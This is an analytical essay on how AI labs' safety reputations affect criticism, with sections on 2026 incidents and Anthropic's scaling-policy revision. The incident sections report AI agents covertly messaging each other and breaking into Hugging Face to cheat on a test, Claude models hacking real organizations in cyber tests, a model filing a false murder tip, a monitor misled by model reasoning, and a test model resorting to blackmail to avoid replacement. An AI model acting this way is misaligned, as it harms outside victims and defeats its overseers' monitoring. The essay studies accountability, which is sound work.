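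Supporting activists may deflect attacks better than making announcements. *Radical Repertoires*, which followed 300 large companies from 1993 to 2007, found that activists challenged companies less often after those companies openly sponsored activism. But companies tended to try this when activists were already targeting them constantly, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action resembles this tactic, and it didn't stop safety advocates from attacking the company's draft bill eight months later.

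The size of the target effect is clearer for activist hedge funds, which buy shares in a company and press it to change course. *Why Activist Hedge Funds Target Socially Responsible Firms* (DesJardine, Marti and Durand, 2020) covers US campaigns between 2000 and 2016, 506 of them according to Rotterdam School of Management. Erasmus University Rotterdam reports that a company's chance of becoming a target rose from 3.04% to 5.11% when its social responsibility score was two standard deviations above its industry's average. A good reputation would have to reduce the harm from each campaign by about 40% to offset that increase.

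DesJardine and his colleagues think the funds treat good works as a sign that managers waste money. The effect was weaker in industries where such works are common and stronger for companies whose financial communication was vague. Later researchers who compared closely matched companies also found that responsible ones were more likely to be targeted. But this was true of funds with social aims as well as other funds, which casts some doubt on the explanation, since funds with social aims have less reason to see good works as waste.

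A hedge fund's attack on Anthropic would fail because the company's founders hold the deciding vote on most questions. The finding matters more for a lab whose ordinary shareholders can replace the board.

### What reputation does after a failure

*The Relationship Between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth* (Godfrey, 2005) sums up the insurance argument as "good deeds earn chits", or favors to call in later. People who think well of a company are more likely to blame its failures on bad luck.

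Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, studied how share prices reacted to 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003, adjusting for the wider market's movement. Social responsibility activities that benefited society at large gave companies some protection, but those aimed at trading partners, such as customers and suppliers, gave none, perhaps because people saw them as ordinary self-interest.

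Other researchers have found similar protection. Flammer (2013) reports that share prices fell less after news of environmental harm if the company had a stronger environmental record. In *CSR as Reputation Insurance*, Minor and Morgan start with two makers of medical stents, Boston Scientific and Guidant, then turn to a broader sample because they don't consider the case definitive. But Flammer also found that, over time, investors punished environmental harm more severely and rewarded good initiatives less. A company therefore can't assume that the public will judge its next failure by the standards that applied when it built its reputation.

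Research on product recalls suggests the opposite. A 2006 study by Mooweon Rhee and Pamela Haunschild, cited in McDonnell and King's study of juries (described below), found that companies with better reputations for quality lost more market share after a recall. The results may differ because investors care about whether the company will keep making money, while customers who paid extra for quality did not get what they paid for.

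*Order in the Court* (McDonnell and King, 2018) found that a good reputation both helped and hurt companies in employment discrimination suits. The study covered large American companies and measured each one's status with Fortune magazine's survey of admired companies. Juries in these cases first decide whether the company discriminated. If they find that it did, they can add punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company rather than compensate the employee.

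In a published study of 519 employment discrimination verdicts, 238 of them against the company, juries were 14% less likely to find a high-status company liable, but when they did, they awarded up to three times as much in punitive damages (Kellogg Insight, *Juries Treat Prestigious Companies Differently in Employment Discrimination Suits*, 2018). In an earlier draft of the study, which covers 556 verdicts, the difference in liability is about 10%, and predicted punitive damages are $3.1 million for a high-status company and $1.3 million for a low-status one. On the draft's figures, a high-status company should expect to pay about twice as much in punitive damages per trial, even after allowing for its better chance of winning. This excludes legal fees and compensation, though winning more often reduces the compensation it should expect to pay.

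McDonnell and King attribute both results to jurors' expectations. While the facts are in doubt, jurors interpret the evidence to fit their good opinion of the company, but once they decide it did wrong, they feel betrayed. The draft and the published version draw on largely the same verdicts, so their agreement is not a replication. Both also leave out settled cases, which tend to be those with the clearest evidence.

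Unlike general prestige, a reputation as a good employer did not make juries less likely to find a company liable. It did raise the damages when they found against the company. McDonnell and King suggest that jurors may not have heard of this reputation until the employee's lawyer used it to argue for a harsher punishment.

Anthropic's reputation for safety is more like a reputation as a good employer than like general prestige, because it concerns the thing that would have gone wrong in an accident. If other audiences behave like these juries, the brand would do little for the company while the cause of an accident was unclear and would make matters worse once the company was plainly at fault. The best reason to doubt this is Flammer's finding that a good environmental record softened investors' reaction to environmental harm. But Flammer studied companies' records rather than their claims,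 and the two can differ widely, as they did at BP, which advertised its environmental conscience before its 2010 oil spill.

### Three disclosures in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had attacked real organizations during tests of hacking ability. The labs had switched off the usual safeguards for these tests. In October, Anthropic disclosed a stranger incident involving the police.

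| | OpenAI: Hugging Face | Anthropic: hacking tests | Anthropic: police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | July, after earlier escapes in May | January, and from April onward | July 18 |
| Who brought it to light | Hugging Face, on July 16 | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| When the lab said its models were involved | July 21 | July 30, with a fourth case in September | October 9 |
| Known harm | Stolen credentials and limited private data | Break-ins, stolen credentials and access to a customer's or company's data | None |
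| Outside investigators | METR and Redwood Research | METR | None announced |

OpenAI's incident was the most serious. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages in an internal software store. They shared ways to reach the internet, and in July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, to look for answers to a test. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 didn't understand what the agents were doing, and the tests resumed.

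OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

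Anthropic compared itself favorably with OpenAI on several points. It said that it had found the incidents through its own review, that its models had used an open connection instead of breaking out, and that the cause was closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, Anthropic largely retracted the last claim. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model had mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. They called the model's reasoning biased and its conduct reckless, and wrote that they should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs.

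In July the cause was still in doubt, and people who trusted Anthropic could accept the milder explanation. By September the company itself had ruled that explanation out. If the jury study's findings apply here, Anthropic's reputation was most dangerous to it then. But any extra punishment would be hard to detect, because Coxon resigned and the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon in the same month.

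### How reporters and victims reacted

The July coverage offers little support for a strong target effect. Kahn and Forlini (2026) wrote in the headline of *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face "in order to cheat on an evaluation". Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) was more restrained about Anthropic, and presented the two disclosures as a single problem of how labs secure their tests. Chan (2026) also presented them this way in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, for the Associated Press, and quoted nobody who thought Anthropic in particular should have known better.

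This isn't good evidence that a good reputation works as insurance either. OpenAI's models had escaped through a software flaw they discovered and had coordinated a large attack, so reporters had more to be alarmed about. Anthropic also published nine days later, when readers were already used to the idea that a lab's models might hack strangers.

OpenAI received some goodwill without having the industry's strongest safety brand. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised its help in investigating the breach and said that no company working in secret would solve AI safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported heavy pressure on OpenAI to publish more. OpenAI did so in August, on the same day that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an independent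 report. OpenAI seems to have earned Delangue's praise by cooperating after the breach, which any lab can do.

The police tip did far less harm but still made news abroad. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form suggesting it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it from Anthropic, on October 7 according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip* (2026).

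Police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report a fake murder tip sent by its AI model, and reminded technology companies that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic reported the tip 81 days after the model sent it. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip* (Sinkewicz, 2026) mentions the invented witness in its headline.

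Nobody can tell how much of the attention came from Anthropic's brand without a case in which a rival's model made the same mistake. The story could be one of the extra attacks in the earlier example, which nobody would have written about a less virtuous company. But a machine that lies to the police about a murder is newsworthy whoever built it. The Fortune article also mentioned six reports of worrying model behavior that OpenAI had disclosed in September, and it didn't mention Anthropic's reputation for safety.

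### What the safety ratings measure

Ratings might show whether Anthropic deserves its reputation, and therefore whether critics hold it to a standard it doesn't meet. The best-known ratings come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. Its summer 2026 index, which covers nine companies, came out on July 7, two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists the top scores.

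| Company | Place | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2.01 | C |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades. Anthropic did not lead in every category. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

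Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was therefore small, at less than four-tenths of a point. Within two days, a journalist still used it against the company. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) contrasted the ranking with reports that Anthropic's technology might have helped the US military target a girls' school in Iran, where a strike killed around 120 girls. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system. He added that even such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

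Krishan's article is the clearest case of the target effect among these stories because it uses the company's good rating as its hook. The accusation would have been grave for any supplier, but the headline works only for a company that someone has called the safest, and a C+ was enough to earn that description.

One weakness of the index is that its scores depend partly on how much a company discloses. Reviewers rely on public data and on what the companies tell them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, and information sharing is one of the six categories. A lab therefore gains points for publishing a lot and loses them for saying little, even if it works carefully. Reviewers also can't mark a company down for a failure that nobody has revealed.

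Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced an index that avoids this problem by testing the models themselves. It combines four public tests with a new one that tries common tricks for getting around a model's refusals, and it gives higher scores to models that refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index helps a customer choose a chatbot, but it can't show whether a lab seals its test environments or tells the victims when something escapes.

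### The penalty for disclosure

Suppose a careful lab has ten incidents in a year, finds eight of them and publishes all eight. A careless lab has twenty, finds five because it does little monitoring, and publishes two. Anyone who judges the labs by their published incidents will conclude that the careful lab is four times as dangerous, although it had half as many incidents.

Something similar had happened to Anthropic in May 2025, when it published a test that placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and told it that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the model usually resorted to blackmail. Nobody had been in danger, and researchers later produced the same behavior in other companies' models, but the story was about Claude. A commentator for O'Reilly strongly commended Anthropic for its openness and thought most other developers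 would have preferred to keep quiet. Disclosure can therefore earn respect as well as bad headlines, though the respect may come from a smaller audience.

How much a disclosure damages a company also depends on whether the news would have come out anyway. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in when OpenAI admitted its part, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. The two victims that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing. Anthropic could probably have stayed quiet for longer, which makes its disclosure better evidence of good faith. But OpenAI's announcement had also made disclosure less damaging than usual, since every lab now faced the same question and OpenAI's incident looked worse.

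Sometimes the lab doesn't control the disclosure. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. Outside testing reduces the advantage a lab gains by staying silent about problems, but only if the lab gives testers access.

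### Comparing a talkative lab with a silent one

A fair comparison of labs would first need a common definition of an incident. A false tip in a spam folder and an attack on a company's servers shouldn't count equally, and a lab that reports both shouldn't look worse than one that reports only the attack.

It would also need the number of chances each lab's models had to misbehave. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Six would be more worrying in a thousand runs, and less worrying if the models had faced more temptation, such as tests with no permitted solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

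Labs would also have to search equally hard, since a lab that never searched would report no incidents. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, which staff found only while gathering transcripts for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Even that search may have gaps. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the victims as simulated.

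The most practical remedy is to have the same outsiders investigate every lab. METR has examined OpenAI's incident and agreed to investigate Anthropic's, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. That agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. A lab that has disclosed no incidents would have to accept similar terms before anyone could say whether it had any.

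Even if labs were investigated equally, the results wouldn't show how much the brand adds to the public's reaction to an incident. To test this, researchers could give people the same account of the police tip and change only the name of the lab. If people judged Anthropic more harshly for the same mistake, the difference would directly measure the target effect. Researchers could also tell half the readers that the lab had reported the mistake itself and the other half that the police had discovered it, which would show how much a company can reduce that penalty by admitting its mistake.

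## The charge of hypocrisy

Critics who catch an AI lab in a failure often also accuse it of hypocrisy. That charge needs separate evidence, because a lab that never claimed to be careful can be reckless without being hypocritical. A lab is hypocritical if it accepts credit for living by a standard but knows that it doesn't, or deliberately avoids finding out.

A politician who campaigns against air travel and then flies to Rome is a hypocrite if she lets voters believe she took the train. If she had promised not to fly this year, she has broken a promise, which she may have made in good faith. If she has changed her mind about flying, she should say so and stop campaigning. She may still believe her speeches but have given in to a cheap ticket, which is weakness of will. Or her father may be dying in Rome, and she can't meet both of her duties. That is an honest dilemma, and we would expect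 her to admit the harm her choice caused.

Because the flight is the same in every version, outsiders have to judge by what she disclosed and whether she went on accepting the credit afterwards. They can also ask whether her reasons for flying would have persuaded her if they had been inconvenient. Companies are harder to judge because they have no single mind. A chief executive may sincerely believe in a pledge that the sales team is working around.

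### Why people resent hypocrites

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and Rand, 2017) argues that people resent a hypocrite's false signal of good behavior more than the bad behavior itself. In its experiments, participants took someone's condemnation of bad behavior as a sign that the speaker didn't behave that way, and found it more convincing than a direct claim to behave well. They judged a hypocrite more harshly than someone who had lied outright about his own conduct, but they were much more forgiving if the hypocrite had admitted that he sometimes did what he condemned. Admitting to an unrelated fault didn't help.

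An AI executive's warnings may work the same way. Someone who hears Dario Amodei describe the dangers of a race to superintelligence might infer that Anthropic isn't racing, though he hasn't said so. If the theory applies to companies, Anthropic could avoid much of the resentment by admitting its own part in the race, but admitting to a badly worded letter would do little.

*Corporate Hypocrisy* (Wagner, Lutz and Weitz, 2009) studied perceived hypocrisy in companies, using an imaginary retailer. Participants learned of the retailer's statement about social responsibility and of conduct that contradicted it. They thought the retailer more hypocritical when the statement came before the conduct than when it came after. A vague statement made in advance did less damage than a specific one. Perceived hypocrisy also fell with "inoculation", in which a company warns people that it may sometimes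 fall short.

On these findings, Anthropic chose the riskiest approach, because it made specific promises years before anyone could test them. It inoculated itself somewhat by reserving the right to revise its safety policy. But this can work only on people who know about the reservation, and far more people hear that Anthropic has promised to be careful than read the policy.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

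On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It is three sentences long and makes roughly this argument:

1. Anthropic warns that AI able to improve itself could concentrate power and escape human control.
2. Anthropic is racing to build such AI first.
3. It uses its safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public.
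4. Meanwhile, it has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.
5. It is therefore not a safe AI company, and people should reject its attempt to amass power.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the coalition behind it "rare", and the list of names supports that description. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. He signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that open-source advocates and AI ethicists signed too. So did the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, three Fields medalists, the head of the Authors Guild and a former prime minister of Nepal. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000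 signatories within a week.

People who think AI is harmless and people who want all AI development to stop both signed the statement, so Anthropic can't attribute it to either group alone, which makes it harder to dismiss. But hypocrisy is an unusually easy charge for opponents to agree on. The political theorist Judith Shklar observed in *Ordinary Vices* (1984) that exposing an opponent as a hypocrite is easier than showing that his convictions are wrong. Soares and Verdon disagree about how dangerous AI is, but both can say that Anthropic doesn't act on its own warnings.

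The number of signatories is therefore good evidence that the brand has united Anthropic's critics, but much weaker evidence that the charge is true. Winning a Fields Medal doesn't give someone special knowledge of how a lab tests its models. Some signatories also have their own interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and a co-founder of Heat Initiative signed six days after the group sued Anthropic and four other companies.

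### How well the premises hold up

Nobody disputes the first premise. When Jacob Coxon resigned, a spokesperson told City AM that Anthropic had "always been transparent" about the benefits and risks of AI. That answers a charge of hiding the risks, but the signatories accuse Anthropic of adding to them.

Plenty of evidence supports the second premise. Constantin reports that CAIS accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed similar evidence in October, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". According to Fortune (2026), Coxon had said on resigning that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

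*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how Anthropic's position on advancing AI changed. Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 to the summer of 2026 and led a research infrastructure team there. By this account, the company was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually came to see progress toward self-improving AI as desirable. Each step may have seemed reasonable to the people who took it, but the company ended up doing what it had once tried to avoid.

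Amodei doesn't really deny that Anthropic wants to be at the front. In his reply to Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that a responsible company has far more influence on its rivals if it is at the frontier. He called the deals and spending ordinary business that predated his call to slow down. The training delay in November counts against saying that Anthropic "races", though it slowed the company only slightly.

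The third premise is true of recruits and probably of some consumers, but there is little sign that investors paid for caution. Amodei answered that the company also gave up a great deal, citing its dispute with the Pentagon, its strict filters for biological questions, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a recent gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. These sacrifices make it unlikely that Anthropic's concern for safety is only a pose, but a company can make them and still be hypocritical about a particular pledge.

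The fourth premise combines several complaints. The word "quietly" is wrong for the best-known case, the February revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company announced in a long public post. It fits the leaked draft bill better. Zarkesh adds the case of zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic keeps no record of what a business customer does with Claude. Anthropic had decided to stop offering it, then reversed the decision, apparently because of competition. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had created a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended that framework as necessary for flexibility.

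Even if every premise is true, the conclusion depends on what "safe" means. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. They could also think it the most careful lab, because if the first company to build superintelligence is likely to lose control of it, the company closest to building it is the most dangerous, however careful its staff are.

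### "Coming regardless"

Anthropic's main defense is that powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it, so it is better to have careful companies at the frontier. Its constitution for Claude calls this position a "calculated bet". If the company believes this, it faces a real dilemma, because dropping out would betray its concern for safety as much as racing does.

The bet can be written down. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if a less careful lab leads, and q the lower chance if Anthropic leads. Anthropic's participation gives it a probability s of leading, but also speeds up the race, which adds a to the risk whoever wins. Without Anthropic, the risk is r. With Anthropic, it is

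s × q + (1 − s) × r + a,

which is lower than r only when

s × (r − q) > a.

With r at 25%, q at 15% and s at 0.3, Anthropic's presence removes three percentage points of risk. If it also adds four points by speeding up the race, the world would be safer without Anthropic, even though it is the more careful lab. The figures are invented, but they show that being more careful than its rivals isn't enough to justify taking part. Its advantage in care and its chance of leading must together be large enough to offset the risk added by the faster race.

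Zarkesh thinks a is large because Anthropic pushes the frontier itself, puts pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and helps Chinese developers who train their models on Claude's outputs. Zarkesh also gives a reason to distrust Anthropic's estimate of r. The company needs a low opinion of its competitors to justify its own speed, so it has an incentive not to notice when they improve. Zarkesh found this hard to see while working there, among intelligent and well-meaning people with the same bias. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, similarly warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", in a statement that Constantin quotes. His warning describes self-deception more than cynicism, but self-deception becomes hypocrisy, in the sense used here, if people at the company avoid looking at the evidence.

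CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, is fairer to the bet than most critics are. CA23 grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. CA23 understands Anthropic's plan as reaching the most capable AI it can control, then pausing to spend its lead on alignment research, but expects that lead to be less than a month. With so little time, a careful lab might have to behave much like a careless one, which would bring q close to r and leave little benefit to offset the acceleration.

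The claim that powerful AI will arrive "regardless" also leaves out timing. One lab's withdrawal might not prevent it but could still delay it, and the delay might be useful. The claim is also partly self-fulfilling, because each new lab gave the others another reason to keep going. OpenAI's founders didn't want to leave the technology to Google, and Anthropic's founders didn't want to leave it to OpenAI.

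In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), argues that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building dangerous AI because others would do it worse also takes on a greater one, to do everything in their power "to *change the circumstances*". He doesn't claim to know whether building it for that reason is moral. His argument gives outsiders a way to test whether someone who claims to face a dilemma is sincere. The politician with the dying father would welcome a fast train to Rome, and a lab that builds dangerous AI only because it can't stop its rivals should be just as eager for something that could stop them all.

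Anthropic passes part of this test because it has called for an option to slow the whole industry, supported SB 53 and made a $20 million political donation. Soares thinks it falls well short of its own ideals and cites, among other examples, a television interview in September. Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon's resignation, and came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". In a 2023 interview, Amodei had put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10% to 25%, though that figure included disasters caused by people or states misusing AI. If he wants the public to demand a slowdown, he should want to alarm a national television audience more than any other.

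Mowshowitz published a mixed verdict three weeks before the statement. He credits Anthropic with bold stands that required substantial sacrifice and with a relatively strong safety culture, though he still considers that culture inadequate. He also finds some of the company's conduct deeply disappointing. In his view, a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. How one judges Anthropic then depends on how hard one thinks AI safety is. If it mainly requires competent people who care, Anthropic has some operations to fix but could succeed. If it requires much more, Mowshowitz thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

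### The February 2026 revision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was its most specific safety promise, so the revision of February 24, 2026 is the best test of the hypocrisy charge. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy required the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The revised policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaced that promise.

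| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If Anthropic can't make a model safe enough | Pause, whatever competitors do | No unconditional promise to pause |
| Strictest safeguards | Required of Anthropic, though largely undefined | Recommended for the whole industry; Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Plans for future safety work | Requirements for each level of danger | Published goals that are "not hard commitments" |
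| Reports on overall risk | No regular schedule | Every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic retained some conditional promises. It aims to follow its recommendations for the industry when it is confident that other developers are doing the same. Time reported that Anthropic would also delay development if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

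Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Second, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, some of the protections might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organization RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argued that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

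The first reason is the least convincing. Uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous makes it harder to persuade other companies to act, but it hardly justifies less caution at Anthropic, which had applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure. The third reason is more serious, but it describes exactly the situation for which people wanted a promise to pause. Anthropic knew in 2023 that competitors might not stop when it did. It had since learned that governments weren't going to step in as soon as it had hoped.

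The reactions were mostly critical. Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) called the revision "a remarkable reversal" for a company that had presented itself as the industry's conscience. The revision came out on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, but Anthropic's stated reasons had nothing to do with the Pentagon, and it refused the Pentagon's terms two days later. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) compared the weakened pledge with a 19,000-word essay, published four weeks earlier, in which Amodei called AI a "serious civilisational challenge". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that Anthropic was dropping its "veneer of safety". If its commitment to safety had been a veneer, the company would have been more hypocritical before the revision than after it.

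The revision didn't strictly break a promise. Anthropic said that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen. It had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the October 2024 version included a footnote about what it might do if a competitor crossed a dangerous threshold without similar protections. The old pledge was also weaker than it sounded. Anthropic had promised to pause if it failed to meet certain standards, but it had left the standards for its most dangerous future models largely undefined. Still, people had relied on the pledge, and they may feel cheated by its withdrawal even if Anthropic was within its rights.

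It doesn't look like weakness of will either, because Anthropic no longer believed it should pause alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping wouldn't help anyone. The company's argument poses a dilemma, but the company hadn't yet had to choose.

The evidence fits a change of mind better than hypocrisy. Anthropic announced the change, explained it and published both versions. It said it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher standards loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. A hypocritical company would have found that option attractive, because it could have kept the credit for high standards without the work of meeting them. Still, Anthropic's reasons for the change all favor its commercial interest, which is grounds for some suspicion. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible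 Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company had revised the document four more times by July.

A company that changes its mind becomes hypocritical if it keeps accepting credit for the standard it gave up. In September, Anthropic cited the RSP when defending its record against Coxon, and City AM described the policy as setting out "when to slow development or strengthen safeguards". That description fits the old policy much better than the new one. It may be the newspaper's own, but if Anthropic encouraged it, the company was still benefiting from a promise it had withdrawn seven months earlier.

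### OpenAI under the same test

OpenAI has revised its mission as well as its safety policies. In its early tax filings as a nonprofit, it said it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly, but later removed that passage. In its filing for 2023, it described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, it said only that it would ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

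Many people noticed that OpenAI had deleted "safely", but this is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it seems, because its 2018 charter had used almost the same shorter wording. The phrase about financial return is stronger evidence. OpenAI created a profit-making arm in 2019 and took billions of dollars from Microsoft, yet it still described itself as free of any need to earn a return. That description had become misleading long before OpenAI dropped it, although the company could reply that a nonprofit controlled the business and that investors' profits were capped. If "hypocrisy" is the right word, it applies to keeping the phrase for so long, since deleting it made the company more honest.

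OpenAI broke its promise to give a fifth of its computing power to the Superalignment team. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received that amount. OpenAI could point out that it had meant to spend the computing power over four years, but it disbanded the team after ten months. Outsiders learned of the shortage only when Jan Leike resigned, and until then the company got credit for an unusually generous pledge. If its leaders knew before he resigned that they wouldn't keep the pledge, this was also hypocrisy, and a clearer case than anything in Anthropic's February revision.

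OpenAI's change to its rules on military use fits the word "quietly" much better than the RSP revision does. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and the public learned of the change after The Intercept noticed it. OpenAI said it had wanted to make the policy clearer. It may have changed its mind for good reasons, as Google presumably thought it was doing when it dropped its weapons pledge a year later. But a company that changes its mind honestly would normally announce it.

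OpenAI revised its frontier safety framework more openly. In April 2025 it wrote that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI made this change ten months before Anthropic made its own, on much the same grounds. OpenAI's was narrower, because it would relax its rules only after a competitor had acted, whereas Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise in advance.

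OpenAI's charter makes a promise that is harder to classify, which is to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to success. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI decides which projects share its values, so it can always say that none qualifies. Nobody can show that OpenAI has broken this promise, and a company that never intended to keep it could have made the same one.

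## Other companies that sold their ethics

Nobody can yet say whether OpenAI would keep its promise to help a safety-conscious rival, but in older industries people have had decades to see how such promises turned out. Volvo marketed its cars as safe, BP presented itself as environmentally responsible, Google told investors it wouldn't be evil, and Ben & Jerry's advertised a social mission. These companies are famous partly for their failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often ethical brands fail, but we can learn from them what damage a failure did and who objected to it.

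### Volvo's seat belt and its monster truck

In 1959 Volvo began selling cars in the Nordic countries with three-point seat belts as standard. Its engineer Nils Bohlin had designed the belt to cross the chest and pelvis, where the body is strongest, and to stay in place under load. Three-point belts already existed, but Volvo Cars credits Bohlin with getting the geometry right. The company patented the design but let anyone use it free, according to Volvo Cars' *Volvo's three-point safety belt turns 50*.

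Volvo gave its seat belt design away, though it could have kept the belt and advertised that no other carmaker had it. This looks like a costly signal that Volvo cared about more than its image, but it may have cost less than it seems. Ford had promoted seat belts and padded dashboards in 1956, Chevrolet outsold it, and many American car executives concluded that safety didn't sell. Rivals who believed that might never have paid Volvo for a license.

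Volvo's worst advertising scandal came three decades later. In October 1990 it ran a television commercial in which a pickup truck with enormous tires drove over a row of cars, crushing all but a Volvo station wagon. Deseret News' *Volvo admits staging advertisements for the car that you can believe in* (1990) reports that Texas's attorney general, Jim Mattox, investigated after a tip. He found that the makers of the commercial had reinforced the Volvos' roofs with wood and then steel, and removed the roof supports from the other cars.

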